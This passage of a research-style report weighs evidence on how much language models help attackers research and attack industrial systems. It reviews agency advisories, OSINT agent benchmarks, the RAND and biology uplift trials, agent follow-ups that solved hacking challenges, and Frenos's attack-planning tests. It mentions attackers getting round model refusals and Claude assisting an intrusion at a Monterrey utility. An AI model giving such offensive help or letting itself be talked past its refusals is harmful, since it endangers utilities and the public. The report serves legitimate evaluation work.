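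War is a better-supported explanation than AI for much of the increase. Sabin's article of 2 December reports that geopolitical events are driving a bigger rise in industrial hacking than AI is. It quotes Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty, who said of the Iranians that "they've taken the gloves off". Tufts's view carries some weight because he was also the source of Claroty's example of AI-assisted research. AI could make research much faster and still explain less of the recent increase than a government's decision to attack.

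Researchers cannot separate the effects of the war and AI by counting attacks. If attacks rose from 10 a month to 100, the war might account for the whole tenfold increase, or it might have caused a fivefold increase that AI then doubled. Mueller told Sabin that Nozomi had seen more probing of internet-connected industrial equipment but that it was hard to tell how much of it AI was driving. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need to know which attackers used it and what similar attackers achieved without it during the same months of the war.

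Some evidence from the autumn suggests that AI may have played a larger role. On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops, and France later blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers quickly work out how to manipulate such equipment. If so, a model was supplying some knowledge of how an industrial process works, which would go well beyond the role the August advisory described. But Recorded Future has not determined whether AI played any part in the refrigeration attacks and has not independently linked CyberAv3ngers' infrastructure to them.

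The public evidence does not support describing AI's effect on the summer water intrusions as "supercharging". For the separate activity in the August advisory, the agencies claim that AI lets attackers write tools much more quickly and easily. They do not claim that AI made exposed controllers easier to find or that it had already made attacks more damaging.

### Why officials are worried anyway

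Attackers have long been able to find exposed controllers, so a shortage of industrial know-how may be one of the main reasons there have not been more attacks. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a model which can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its importance, as Claude did at Monterrey, supplies the know-how whose scarcity has been "rationing this class of attack". If that is right, a modest improvement in attackers' know-how could lead to many more attacks, because they can already reach the targets.

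Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, argued, like Greig, that AI has made it easier for people who could not have written a working script before to produce one from a published weakness. Proctor described the activity in the August advisory as the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and said that the second half is "cheap once the first half is done".

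How much work an attack takes depends on what the attackers want. Assante and Lee, and later Green and colleagues, thought that manipulating a process in a planned way would take a lot of further work at each plant. Stopping a pump or locking out its operator takes much less. The summer's pressure changes and boil-water notices suggest that even fairly crude interference can alarm the public and force a utility to respond, which may be all that a government at war wants.

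Officials also have good reason to issue warnings before the evidence is complete. A warning issued only after AI-written software had demonstrably damaged a plant would come too late for that plant. Officials might never get such proof, because a script can work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Most of the agencies' recommendations would be sensible even if the agencies had overestimated AI's role. They tell owners to list their controllers, disconnect them from the internet, install updates and restrict who can log in. Some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection, so a warning that prompts them to check does some good.

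The unpublished evidence matters more for decisions about AI. For example, a rule that stopped models from writing software for industrial controllers would also affect the engineers who maintain those controllers. To judge whether the rule was worthwhile, a regulator would need to know how many attackers could not have written their tools without a model, and the advisory does not indicate this.

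## Tests of language models at public-source research

Unlike the public cases, controlled experiments can measure what a language model adds to someone's research. Few published experiments concern infrastructure, so most of the evidence on models as researchers comes from tests on shopping, politics, medicine and computer security analysis.

### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model that can use search tools and take many steps without further instructions, whereas a plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training. If someone asks the agent to compare the opening hours of ten museums, it runs a search, reads some of the results and extracts the hours. It then works out which museums are missing and where pages conflict, and searches again. When it has filled the gaps or used up its allotted steps, it compares the hours and writes a summary.

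*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with earlier software for public-source intelligence. Each older program did one job, such as copying web pages or picking out names, and performed predictably. A language model can take on a new job described in ordinary words, which makes it more flexible but harder to test.

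An agent can go wrong at any step. Its search may miss the best page, it may confuse two museums with similar names, and its summary may leave out a doubt stated on the original page. Evaluators can't tell which step failed if they score only the finished summary, or how errors from several steps combine if they test only one step.

### How researchers have tested models, and the gaps

The survey by Palmieri and colleagues, from July 2026, covers 74 studies. They test models in several ways:

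- Quizzes measure what a model knows. On one multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91%, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts.
- Sorting and extraction tests use real text. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at recognising which Twitter posts concerned cybersecurity, but chatbots did about 25% worse than specialised models at picking out names and technical details.
- Demonstrations show an agent completing tasks that its developers chose and often kept private, so nobody else can repeat them.
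- User studies ask professionals to use or judge a model's output. Two of the main ones had only ten participants each.
- Workflow tests follow a professional's job from beginning to end.

Multiple-choice quizzes are probably the least informative tests of research ability, because they include the right answer among the options, while a researcher has to find the answer and recognise it.

More than 20 of the studies describe invented information as a serious concern, but only one measured how often a complete public-source system produced it, finding a rate of 4%. That system worked from a private collection of documents, and Palmieri and colleagues treat the figure as a best case. They also found that 14 studies focused mainly on collecting information and only six on verifying it. The field has no shared public test for comparing systems.

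Researchers had also tested the agents only in conditions where nobody tried to mislead them, but public sources sometimes contain false information. One study in the survey estimated that about 9% of nearly two million posts from specialist intelligence communities on Twitter were misinformation. In another, ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports as real ones.

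The survey's compilers chose the studies by judgement rather than by a repeatable search, and 14 of the 74 concern unrelated fields such as surgery and quantum computing. The survey also gives particular prominence to an agent that Palmieri helped develop. Its list of gaps is still useful, but work missing from these 74 studies may exist elsewhere.

### CyberThreat-Eval

The most realistic test in the survey, *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), comes from Microsoft. It is based on the work of analysts there, who turn public reports of cyber attacks into advice for customers. For much of the test, the analysts' own judgements serve as the answer key. *CyberThreat-Eval* tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on security tasks.

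| Stage | Task | Range of results across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Choose which of 488 articles deserve study | Accepted 91–100% of the useful articles, but only 27–40% of the articles they accepted were useful |
| Triage | Give each accepted article a priority | Matched the analysts 55–60% of the time |
| Deep search | Find web pages that add to each of 55 articles | 0.2–3.5 pages with new information per article |
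| Drafting | Extract technical traces of the attack | 69–88% of the extracted traces were correct |
| Drafting | Identify the attackers' techniques | 18–35% of the named techniques were correct, and the models found 14–23% of the full list |
| Drafting | Describe who was responsible | 1.5–3.7 out of 5 for accuracy |
| Drafting | Explain how the attack happened | 3.5–4.6 out of 5 for accuracy |

The triage scores are more useful than they look. GPT-4o's percentages imply that it accepted about 273 articles, 98 of them useful, and missed only one useful article. An analyst would have to read about 175 irrelevant articles but could skip more than 200 others.

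The models did better when the answer was stated in the text than when they had to infer it. They were fairly good at extracting traces of an attack and explaining how it happened, but poor at recognising techniques from a description of what the attackers did. Some errors looked convincing. In one, a model presented the identifier for a version of some code as the fingerprint of a malicious file.

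The deep search score is weaker evidence than the others. Another language model graded each page on whether it added anything to the original article, not on whether the new information was true or important. GPT-4o took about eight minutes per article. Microsoft's analysts said they typically needed several hours to analyse an incident, but that covers the whole job, so the two figures can't be compared.

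Palmieri and colleagues conclude from this test that no model produced reports on complex attacks that analysts would accept. Chen and colleagues are more positive, concluding that models can substantially reduce analysts' workload but still need human supervision. Their scores support this view, at least for explaining how an attack happened, where o3-mini scored above 4.4 on all six measures of quality. Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are too old to indicate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

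CyberThreat-Eval also tests defenders' research. The models start from an article about an attack that has already happened, whereas an attacker starts from an organisation and may need facts that nobody has collected in one place. The analysts' scoring scheme gives nearly every type of incident involving industrial control systems the highest priority, but the paper does not report results for those incidents separately. Nobody timed analysts on the same tasks with and without a model, so the test cannot measure uplift.

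### Randomised comparisons with search

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a randomised experiment in which 90 people chose which of two cars would better suit a delivery business. The right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. Each person made five such choices, with up to ten searches for each.

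People with the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, about half the 3.4 minutes taken by people with the search engine. On the four routine choices, the model group answered correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers could not build a tool on a model that searched the web when they ran the experiment. They therefore used a model without web search, and did not let participants converse with it.

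In a later, larger study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, 1,147 people researched political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Belief in true statements rose, and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users took about 10% less time, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for the search users. Two survey experiments by Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google in how much people learned.

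The time saving was probably larger in the shopping experiment because each choice needed four measurements and some arithmetic, all of which the model could provide in one answer. The political task was more open-ended, and participants still had to read and think about what they found. If so, models should save attackers more time on narrow questions that combine several facts than on learning about an unfamiliar subject.

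A medical experiment gives a reason to doubt that beginners benefit at all. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of a patient and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. The control group, who could use any method and mostly chose web search or their own knowledge, did significantly better than the chatbot users.

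The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, users often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. An untrained person researching industrial equipment could have both problems. An agent might reduce the first problem by collecting the details itself, as Claude did on the Monterrey utility's network.

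Ordinary search, the baseline in these experiments, has also changed since they began. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the browsing of 1,065 Americans for up to two weeks early in 2026 and found that AI-written summaries appeared on about 42% of Google searches. Participants who had the summaries hidden clicked on ordinary results more often but reported finding information just as easily. Unless researchers hide the summaries, a trial that compares chatbots with ordinary search is comparing them with a tool that often includes AI help. The measured uplift from chatbots could then shrink even as AI contributes more to research overall.

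### What people do when the model is wrong

For one car in the last choice of the shopping experiment, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. In that choice, 47% of people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine.

Of the 51 people in the model group, 30 asked the model only one question about this choice. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it. No one in the group who got a wrong figure asked about it again, even though the figure was implausibly small for a large car. Afterwards, the model group and the search group rated their tools equally reliable.

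Participants received a flat fee with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to check. An attacker has more at stake and might be more careful. But people also fail to check when the original source is in front of them. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, some with the help of an AI assistant. Helpful assistance raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and reduced the time taken by up to 25%. When the researchers had the assistant give plausible false answers, accuracy fell by 29 points for short videos and 32.5 for long ones, largely because people relied on the answer and skipped the video.

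In a second shopping experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted any figure to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. These warnings raised accuracy on the difficult choice from 26% to between 53% and 58%, because more people asked a follow-up question. Nearly half still chose wrongly, and the method cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-written answers against a document. People worked faster with the most relevant passages than with the whole document, and the quality of their work was similar. They were also fast when shown another AI's explanation of whether the answer was supported, but they trusted the explanation too much and became less accurate.

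### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent collects the opening hours of ten museums, each entry is 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole list is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

On average, nine of the ten entries will be right, so the list will look accurate to anyone who checks one or two. But about two in three lists will contain at least one mistake.

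An accuracy of 90% is realistic for some current tools. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, a test conducted for the New York Times on 4,326 searches found that Google's AI summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. If errors were independent, that improvement would raise the chance that all ten items in a list are correct from about 20% to 39%. The test did not measure how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary search results.

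In benchmarks from 2025, agents rarely completed long lists without errors. *WideSearch* (2025) set agents 200 tasks that each required collecting many simple facts into a table. The best system succeeded on only 5% of the tasks, and most scored close to zero, while several people checking one another's work could get nearly everything right if they had enough time. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores single entries, rows and complete tables separately, so an agent can get most entries right and still fail a task. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which also required deeper reasoning, agents averaged 2.39%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores are out of date, but a long list will still contain more errors than a short one if the accuracy of each entry is the same.

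Checking can make a large difference. If a check finds and corrects a share c of the errors, and never spoils a correct entry, the accuracy of each entry rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × c

If each entry has a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9) and checking corrects 80% of wrong entries (c = 0.8), each checked entry is 98% likely to be right. Checking all ten entries raises the chance of a perfect list from 35% to about 82%, and checking only five raises it to about 53%.

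Real checks may achieve less. Chen and colleagues also tested a system that compares a model's output with outside databases. According to their results table, it raised the share of correct technical traces by 2 to 5 percentage points, although their text gives the gain as 26 points. The system also made extraction with GPT-4o take almost four times as long.

The arithmetic also holds only if errors are independent, and often they are not. If an agent takes all ten opening times from one outdated tourist site, most of them may be wrong at once. Another site that copied the same list would appear to confirm them. Asking the same model again may not help either, because it may repeat its mistake.

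### What carries over to infrastructure research

The findings about people's behaviour are the most likely to apply to infrastructure. Participants accepted plausible errors about cars and videos, and someone who knows little about industrial equipment is less able to notice errors about it. The medical experiment's findings about incomplete questions should also apply to newcomers, but less to state hackers or engineers, who know what to ask. The time savings probably apply to looking up public facts, although the ratios of 2.1 and 1.1 come from old models and may be far too low for an agent that can search hundreds of pages.

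A model's error rate on general engineering questions does not predict its error rate on questions about a particular plant. A mistake about how pumps work is fairly easy to catch, because thousands of textbooks and web pages describe pumps and most of them agree. A detail about one plant may appear in a single old document, or nowhere public. If the model invents such a detail, an outsider has nothing to compare it with. Even when the model cites a genuine document, the detail may be wrong, because plants often change after their documents are written.

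How much an error matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone looking for any poorly protected organisation can work from a list that is 90% right and discard the failures, but someone planning a precise change to one industrial process may need every important detail to be right.

These experiments are also a poor test of the aggregation argument, which concerns conclusions that nobody has published, because the researchers knew the answers in advance. The experiments gave the models little reason to refuse, whereas a model might decline some questions about a water utility. Unlike RAND's randomised trial, none of them set participants an attack task.

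## The RAND randomised trial of AI help for attackers

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps people with limited hacking skills carry out cyber attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned it. The trial found little statistically significant evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack, although beginners with AI did somewhat better on the easiest attack. RAND published these results in May 2026, and a month later it reported that newer models could complete the same tasks almost on their own.

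### How the trial worked

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 participants in several skill tiers, from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. None was meant to represent an expert attacker. The researchers gave half of the participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups.

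The tasks resembled those in hacking competitions and covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers arranged them into three attack chains of increasing difficulty. Each chain was a series of questions that made up a complete simulated attack. Participants had eight hours.

People in the AI group had chatbot access to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main results combine these models, so a weak one could have lowered the average.

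The trial's main advantage over public cases such as Monterrey is random assignment, because the control group provides an estimate of how the participants with AI would have done without it.

Interpreting the estimate depends on whether the control groups could search the web. In their summary of the trial, Aguirre and colleagues state that these groups had no AI access but do not mention web search. If search was allowed, the trial measured uplift over ordinary search. Otherwise, some of the measured gain may be help that a search engine would also have given. To allow search, the researchers would have had to block the AI-written summaries that search engines now show.

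An older and cruder experiment did make this comparison explicit. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes cyber war games held in June 2023 in which participants with different amounts of hacking experience used either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. But the ChatGPT of 2023 was so much weaker than the models in RAND's trial that the earlier results are little help in interpreting RAND's.

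### What RAND found

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher with AI | 5 points higher with AI |
| Time taken by those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing whole chains as "generally statistically insignificant" in every skill tier. The differences in speed were also not significant.

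The harder chains provide little information about uplift because almost everyone fails them, so only a very helpful tool would show an effect. If none of 39 people completes a chain, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, which could be enough for an attacker with many possible targets.

The speed figures have a different weakness, because they cover only people who finished within the eight-hour limit. Suppose four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 12 hours without AI, and half as long with it. Without AI, only the first two finish in time, averaging 5 hours. With AI, all four finish, averaging 4 hours. The measured speed-up is only 1.25, even though everyone's true speed-up is 2. The trial's figure of 2.2 for novices could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because it may rest on very few people.

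### Why an 18-point gain may be no gain

Whether the difference of 18 percentage points could be due to chance depends on how many people were in each group and how many of them succeeded. RAND's summary gives neither these numbers nor confidence intervals, so any illustration has to use invented numbers.

Dividing 157 people equally between two skill tiers, and each tier equally between AI and control, gives about 39 people per group. If 16 of the 39 novices without AI completed the chain (41%) and 23 of the 39 with AI did (59%), the difference would be 18 percentage points, or seven people.

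The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With both rates near 50% and 39 people in each group, this is

1.96 × √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift therefore runs from about −4 to +40 points. The data would fit a model that slightly hindered novices, one that had no effect, or one that helped them enormously. If the model had no effect, and everyone had a 50% chance of success, luck alone would still produce a gap of at least seven people in one direction or the other about one time in seven.

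With 39 people in each group, a trial would detect a true gain of 18 points only about a third of the time, so a result like this is not evidence that AI does nothing. Detecting that gain four times out of five would take about 120 people in each group. Detecting a true gain of 5 points as reliably would take more than 1,500 in each group.

The margin of error also depends on how hard the task is. If only 2 of the 39 people without AI and 9 of the 39 with AI had completed the chain, the difference would still be seven people, but the margin would shrink to about 15 points and the result would just reach significance. Aguirre and colleagues treat the evidence for uplift among novices as limited, which suggests that the real result was closer to the first example.

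The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more, but if each group's gain has a margin of error of 22 points, the difference between the gains has a margin of about 31.

Small samples and null results are common in this kind of research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier human studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One trial split 30 experts among three groups, another compared 15 teams, and a laboratory study had eight participants. None of the three found significant uplift, but studies of that size could detect only very large effects.

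### Gains at the start of the chain

The RAND finding most relevant to reconnaissance is that AI's uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

A large gain at the start can almost disappear by the end of a chain. Suppose that a chain has five steps. Without AI, a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the first step and a 60% chance at each of the other four. The chance of completing the whole chain is

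0.5 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 6.5%

If AI raises the chance at the first step to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance of completing the chain becomes

0.8 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 10.4%

The first step improves by 30 percentage points but the whole chain by only 4. In groups of 39, a 4-point difference is one or two people, too few for a trial of this size to detect. So onboarding uplift could be real, and important to someone who wants to start learning, even though the results for whole chains were not statistically significant.

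More people would still reach the second step, and some of them might get further with more than eight hours or with someone else's help. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who are more persistent because of AI. It also recommends that researchers focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In the example, raising the chance at any later step from 60% to 96% would affect the whole chain as much as the improvement at the first step, because both multiply the chance of success by 1.6.

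The trial can't show whether the chatbot taught novices new skills or mainly kept them from getting discouraged. New skills would probably help a determined attacker too. Encouragement might matter less to someone with a strong motive, but more to a casual intruder who would otherwise lose interest. A third group given a good beginners' tutorial and no AI would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether novices needed a language model or only a decent introduction.

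*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. Some participants with little or no knowledge of such competitions used AI to learn unfamiliar concepts, and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached. Others wrote poor prompts and kept asking again, hoping for a better answer. The same chatbot can therefore teach some beginners and waste other beginners' time, and a trial's average combines both effects.

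Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped most when people were starting an unfamiliar task. Reconnaissance against industrial systems would be unfamiliar to most novices, so AI may help them with it too. However, they report no separate result for reconnaissance. Real attacks often begin with reconnaissance, but they do not describe the first questions in the trial that way.

### How often the models refused

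Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. They made up about a fifth of the AI group, or roughly 16 people.

These are shares of people, so they do not show what share of harmful requests a model refuses, which Talos's logs did not show either. Someone who makes more requests is more likely to be refused at least once. If each person made 10 requests, and every request was equally likely to be refused, a refusal rate of about 7% would be enough for half of them to be refused at least once. If each made 100 requests, a rate of about 0.7% would be enough. RAND's summary does not include the number of requests or the number of people who never got the help they wanted.

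The trial therefore measured the effect of the models together with their safeguards. The uplift could have been larger with models that never refused, such as a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, or smaller with stricter safeguards.

Models may also refuse less often in reconnaissance, where many questions look ordinary, than in this trial, where participants asked for help breaking into systems.

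### Whether beginners gain more than experts

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimates for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. In Talos's case studies, by contrast, the attackers who built the most with AI were already skilled.

An analysis of a hacking competition, published in March 2026, also suggests the opposite. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams with AI agents were considerably more productive than those without, while less skilled teams did worse with agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days.

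The competition was much larger than RAND's trial, but the organisers did not randomly assign AI to teams, so teams that entered with agents may have differed from the others in skill, money or enthusiasm. The analysis also left out teams that attempted no challenge. This removed 36 of the 156 registered AI teams and 379 of the 1,337 human teams, so 77% of AI teams made at least one attempt, compared with 72% of human teams. Chance could explain that gap. But if AI mainly helps people get started, excluding teams that never started would miss some of its effect.

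The two sets of results may be compatible. On an easy task, skilled people succeed without help and have little room to improve. If 90% of technical participants could finish the easiest chain without AI, a model could raise their completion rate by at most 10 percentage points. On a difficult task, skilled people may be the only ones who know enough to use a model's advice. Beginners would then gain more than experts on easy tasks and less on hard ones. RAND's harder chains could have tested this, but too few people completed them.

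### The biology trial

A similar trial in biology had much the same result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Of the 77 with language models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

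The biology trial is clearer about its baseline, because the control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and the researchers blocked language models on their computers and network. Like RAND's trial, it found that models helped people make early progress but did not significantly increase completion. People with models got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of them reached the step. Two trials in very different fields suggest that chatbots from 2025 helped beginners start difficult work more than finish it. This agreement makes RAND's onboarding finding somewhat more believable, although neither trial was designed mainly to test it.

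Novices seem to have gained more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Researching a utility is also computer work and needs no laboratory skill. But in the programming part, each participant typically completed only one task, which is much shorter than an attack or a serious investigation of a target.

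A later analysis of participants' conversations with the models in the laboratory trial suggests that weak models were part of the reason for the null result (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also coped less well than 2026 models with poorly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if its participants were no better at using AI.

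Trials have difficulty keeping up with such changes. One of the biology researchers notes, in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The researcher also points out that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, in which case the trial would underestimate what practised users could achieve.

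### The same challenges with newer models

RAND's trial was out of date before its results appeared. In a follow-up published in June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs and work through a task as an agent. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set for less than $20. The researchers gave them simple instructions that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

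The trial's null result for chatbots may not hold for agents. In 2025, participants with a chatbot had to understand its advice, apply it and notice when it failed, and almost none completed the harder chains. An agent does this work itself. If novices can install and direct an agent that nearly always succeeds, it could raise the success rate by nearly 100 percentage points on chains that almost nobody completes without help.

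The follow-up did not test that condition, because the researchers ran the agents themselves and recruited no novices. It provides the model-only comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but for newer models than the trial participants used. Its results may not carry over to novices, because in a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, models did far better alone than with members of the public. The gap should be smaller with an agent that needs only a short instruction, and Sperisen and colleagues say that chatbots can help people install one. They conclude that people without expertise can now carry out these attacks. This is probably right for the challenges they tested, but a randomised trial with agents would be better evidence.

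In at least one run, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so the time and cost recorded for that run may be lower than they would have been from a fresh start. This is unlikely to change the overall result, because the agents finished well within the eight-hour limit.

Models have improved again since April. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest simulated network AISI had built. According to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network represented the office IT of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, so the result is about IT rather than operational technology. The day before, the NCSC had published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands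 a response* (2026).

Simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. After earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access to the network, but warned that its test networks lacked some of the protections of real ones. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Tests of attackers alone also leave out any help defenders get from AI.

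### From hacking challenges to research on a utility

None of RAND's chains tested research on operational technology, and the trial differed from such research in ways that could make its results overstate or understate how much AI helps with it.

In a hacking challenge, the organisers choose the target and guarantee that it has a weakness. An attacker researching utilities must decide which one to study, and may spend days on one that turns out to be well protected. The trial did not measure this work, although an AI research agent could do much of it, so RAND's estimates could understate how much AI helps with reconnaissance.

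Challenges also give quick feedback. If a chatbot's advice is wrong, the next step usually fails and the participant can ask again. An attacker who is only reading about a treatment plant gets no such warning of a factual error, and might discover it much later or never. Models could therefore be less reliable for reconnaissance than they were in the trial.

The trial also differs from reconnaissance of a plant in what the attacker lacks. Participants mostly lacked general skills, which a model can teach or, as an agent, supply. Someone studying a plant needs unpublished facts about it as well, which even a stronger model could not give an outsider. The follow-up is relevant here because agents that make break-ins easier could let more attackers read a utility's private files.

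The trial's early-stage gains are the part most likely to apply to OT. Many capable hackers know almost nothing about industrial equipment, so they are beginners here even if RAND would have classed them as technical participants. A model could give them the kind of introduction that seems to have helped RAND's novices. At Monterrey, Claude gave a similar introduction to an intruder who had not asked for one. But RAND grouped people by general technical skill and did not test experienced hackers on unfamiliar industrial systems, so neither the 18-point estimate nor the 5-point one can be applied to such hackers.

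## Tests of attack planning against industrial systems

RAND's trial included no industrial equipment, but several other studies reported in 2026 tested language models on operational technology (OT). Their results range from near-total failure to complete success, partly because they tested different abilities. In one study, models had to plan attacks using facts the researchers supplied. In another, they mostly had to interpret engineering files and recorded network traffic, and in others they could operate equipment. Only some of these tasks resemble reconnaissance, and none of the studies is known to have compared people using a model with people using ordinary search.

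### The Frenos study

In October 2026, the industrial security company Frenos released the largest of these studies. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. Frenos asked for a complete attack plan in 2,520 of them (about 15%). It gave the models information about potential targets, and they had to work out how to achieve a particular objective.

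| Models | Success at constructing complete plans |
|---|---|
| The three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, did better than three frontier models. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot look for the reason.

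Refusals are one possible explanation. If a model refuses a share r of requests and succeeds at a share q of the rest, its score is

(1 − r) × q

Sabin does not report how often the models refused or whether Frenos counted refusals as failures, so the low scores may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. If refusals counted as failures and all the frontier models could produce a successful plan 90% of the time when they tried, a score of 17.9% would mean that a model had refused about 80% of requests, and 31.9% would mean about 65%. An attacker may be able to get round a refusal, as most of the users in Talos's logs eventually did, but rewording a request does not help much if the model lacks the ability.

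Chance might explain the smaller differences. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 250, and the 4.3-point difference between 36.2% and 31.9% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The gap between 32% and 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

The most important missing detail is how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded. Sabin does not report whether experts read the plans, another language model graded them, or software checked them against a model of the target. A grader with a checklist could pass a plan that has all the expected elements but would fail in practice because of one wrong assumption about the equipment. Sabin also mentions no attempt to test a plan on real or simulated equipment, so the 90% figure does not measure how likely an attack is to work.

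The figure also does not measure how well a model can find information about a target, because Frenos had already supplied that information and the study tested whether models could use it. In a real attack, someone would first have to collect the information, and some of it would probably be missing, out of date or wrong. The other 85% or so of the tests may have covered work closer to reconnaissance, but Sabin does not describe them.

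In the article, Harry Thomas, Frenos's chief technology officer, said AI could help attackers quietly map an industrial network because it "doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said agents can already do reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts. Both claims are plausible, and Claude explored the Monterrey utility's network, but the planning scores are not evidence for either claim.

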